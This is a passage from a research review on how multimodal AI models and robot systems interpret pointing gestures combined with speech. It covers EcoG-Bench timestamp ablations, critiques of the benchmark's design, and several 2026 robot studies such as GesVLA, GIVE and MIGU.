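Research on still images, where timing plays no role, also suggests that pointing itself is difficult for these models. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked questions about objects that a hand was pointing at, seen from the pointing person's viewpoint. People scored 95.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3% and random guessing 30.2%. The models often chose whatever was close to the hand or stood out visually. Training on simulated images raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from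 58.1% to 72.0% on real photographs, so at least some of the weakness probably comes from a lack of training examples.

### What timestamps add

Gemini 3 Pro's 17.0% came from giving it a video file with sound. Zhou and colleagues then gave the same model two still frames per second, each labelled with its time, and a transcript with the start and end time of every word. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and people checked it. The score rose to 42.9%. The researchers also removed each kind of timestamp separately:

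| Input | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Frames and transcript, with all timestamps | 42.9% | 48.1% |
| Without word times | 34.0% | 45.9% |
| Without frame times | 21.7% | 30.4% |

The frame times mattered most, especially for silent pointing. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's score on level 1 fell from 59.0% to 14.4%. This is unsurprising, since a sequence of pictures alone doesn't show how many milliseconds have passed.

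Removing the word times made no difference to its timing on level 1, which has no words. The effect was largest on level 4, where the share of correct times fell from 68.4% to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's share fell less, from 75.0% to 66.7%.

Removing the frame times on level 4 barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct times, from 68.4% to 68.2%, but its score on all three tests fell by almost half, from 34.2% to 17.7%. The model was probably copying the time of "this" from the transcript. A copied time often passes because people tend to point as they speak, and the annotators had also used the word times to help them label the strokes. But without frame times, the model could no longer look up which frame showed the hand at that moment, so it lost track of the target. A correct time is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the gesture, at least when it has a word-timed transcript.

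In the timestamped input, other software has already located each word in time, a person has corrected the text, and every picture has an exact clock reading. The model has to recover all of this itself when it is given the video file. Gemini 3 Pro can identify many more targets with this help, so the 17.0% underestimates its ability to interpret pointing. The higher score does not show whether the interface loses the timing when it prepares the video or the model receives the timing and fails to use it. Researchers could help separate these explanations by adding a visible clock to the video and leaving everything else unchanged.

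The experiment also changes how Gemini 3 Flash compares with the other models. In the main results, it received video with sound and scored 7.0%, below Qwen3-VL-30B at 11.4%. Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5-mini, which scored 3.3%, can't take sound, so they received timestamped frames and a transcript without word times. With that same input, shown in the table's third row, Gemini 3 Flash scores 45.9%. As in the robot tests of GPT-6 Astra, the interface can matter more than the choice of model.

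With all the timestamps, scores still dropped between one referent and two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.9% on level 2 and 34.5% on level 3, and it completed 25.5% of whole clips, compared with 96.2% for people. These models are now fairly old, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Succeeding without listening

EcoG-Bench requires a model to use gestures, because "this" could mean almost anything in the scene, but it may not require the model to use speech as well. The benchmark gives the number of referents in advance and requires the model to list them in order. People normally point in the order in which they speak, so a model could find the two gestures in "put this here" and list the earlier one first without using the sound. Running the level 3 and 4 clips without sound or a transcript would show how well this works.

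Harder clips could include a hand movement that isn't pointing at anything, or a speaker who points at one cup and then says "no, that one". The number of gestures would no longer equal the number of referents, so the model would have to use the speaker's words to decide which gestures to keep.

The six templates also make the language very predictable. In ordinary conversation, speakers often add a noun, as in "put this cup here", and most participants in the Refer360 study preferred to combine speech with gestures. Zhou and colleagues discouraged descriptions, which kept models from guessing the target from the text but also removed information that a robot would often have. One template requires a gesture time for "it" in "take it", although "it" usually refers to something already mentioned and needs no gesture.

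The list of candidates makes scoring easier because the researchers don't have to decide whether "beaker" is an acceptable name for a cup. But it also limits the model's choices to six to eight things, which a robot would have to identify for itself. The researchers also selected clips in which every target is visible in the last frame, so the model never has to remember a target that has gone out of view.

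The time test is stricter than most robots need. If a model picks the right screwdriver and the right spot on the bench but misjudges the time of the gesture stroke by a few hundred milliseconds, EcoG-Bench counts the answer as a failure, even though a robot acting on it could still do the job. Timing still helps show why a model failed, so it may be better to report the timing score separately.

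*A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) does this for the reverse task, in which a system produces pointing gestures to accompany speech. The best system and recorded human motion get almost the same combined score for timing and direction (0.719 and 0.720), and which one scores higher depends on how much timing error the score allows. On direction alone, the system pointed more accurately than the recorded people did (0.905 against 0.767).

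### Robots that act on words and gestures

EcoG-Bench ends with an answer on a screen, so it can't show whether a robot would pick up the screwdriver. Several robot studies from 2026 include physical action, but most make the timing easier.

*GesVLA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the command "Pick this up and put it there" on a table with at least seven objects. The system receives the words as text and selects key video frames, in which the hand pauses. It then estimates the targets from these frames and the positions of the wrist and index finger. It identified both targets, a block and a plate, in 94.3% of 88 test scenes. A general model, Qwen3.5-plus, did so in 38.6% when it received the key frames. It often chose the object closest to the fingertip instead of the one along the line of the finger.

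A robot arm using the full system then completed 50 of 60 trials across three tasks, such as picking out several bananas and peppers in the order someone pointed at them. A similar robot model trained with written descriptions of the objects' appearance and position, instead of gestures, completed 19. This is good evidence that pointing can replace a long description in a cluttered scene. But the system identifies gestures by their pauses and order, so the test doesn't show whether it could use the timing of speech.

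In *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person points at a peach, mango or carrot, waits for the robot to pick it up, and then holds out an open palm to receive it. *GIVE* overlays the robot's camera image with the hand's skeleton and a line extending from the finger, and uses a general model to describe in words what the person is requesting. With these additions, the robot completed 24 of 30 handovers. The robot model π0.5, trained without them, completed none, although it moved towards the right object in 14 trials.

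In a separate test with 20 trials, drawing the skeleton and the line raised a general model's accuracy at naming the target from 40% to 90%. As with EcoG-Bench's timestamps, the model did much better once other software had made the relevant information explicit. The person also has to hold a gesture for a full second before the system queries the general model for a description, which then takes almost five seconds on average. A quick "put this here" would probably be over before the system had interpreted the first gesture.

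*DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the gesture with a click on the robot's camera image. The user can type "pick up this block" and click on the block, or only click. For kinds of objects the robot had not trained on, it succeeded in every trial with clicks and in 16.7% with language alone. Clicking is reliable because it gives the robot the exact pixel the person means, but the person needs a screen and a free hand.

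The study closest to a natural spoken command is *MIGU*, by Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026). The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes what the person says, and the system records the pointing direction when the fingertip slows down. GPT-5.6 Sol then lists the objects or areas that fit the words and gives each a confidence score. The system multiplies this score by how well the candidate fits the pointing direction:

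belief in a candidate ∝ fit with the gesture × fit with the words

Suppose one bottle scores 0.6 for matching the gesture and 0.2 for matching the words, and a second bottle scores 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each bottle's scores gives 0.12 and 0.24, so the system gives the second bottle a probability of 67%, although the finger points more directly at the first.

If the probabilities are close, the robot can ask one yes-or-no question. In one trial, the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, which become 57% and 43% if we ignore the other candidates. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for a correct choice and loses c points for asking a question. It would then average 0.57 points by acting immediately and 1 − c points by first asking a question that separates the two bottles. The robot should therefore ask if c is less than 0.43.

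On 100 real scenes, the system found the right target 83% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% without the words and 46% without the gesture. On a wheeled humanoid robot, the system planned correctly in 83.3% of trials without questions and 91.7% with them, a difference of two trials out of 24 (eight tasks with three trials each).

Lu and colleagues' system uses a language model to detect when an instruction contains two pointing references, and then looks for a target twice. They demonstrate commands that specify both an object and a destination, but their accuracy figures don't separate these from commands with a single target. It is therefore unclear whether the robot's accuracy would drop from one referent to two as much as it does for the models in EcoG-Bench.

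*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes longer sequences of gestures. The benchmark pairs videos of people at a table with written instructions and matching tasks for a simulated robot arm. In 195 of its 3,000 examples, the robot has to infer the task from gestures or hand movements. Across all the examples, people wrote correct plans 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.8%. When Gemini planned and π0.5 moved the arm, the two completed 16.3% of tasks in simulation and 14.0% on a real robot.

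*Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later improved the planning part. Its system tracks every object through the video and scores how strongly the hand and forearm indicate it at each moment. It then looks for the best sequence in which the person points at one or more objects and then at a destination, a pattern that can repeat. This rule determines which gestures can mean "this" and which can mean "here", which is part of what the spoken words do in EcoG-Bench.

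On tasks involving gestures or ambiguous references, the system planned correctly 64.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a general model with 32 billion parameters. When that general model was given the system's evidence as text, it scored 57.4%, so most of the improvement came from better information about the hands and objects. Pointing remained the hardest part. A hand often sweeps across other objects as it withdraws, and a finger aimed at a tray can appear to touch a basket in the camera image. Under a stricter test that also required all other objects to stay in place, the system solved only 16.9% of the pointing tasks, even though a program checked the plans and no robot had to carry them out.
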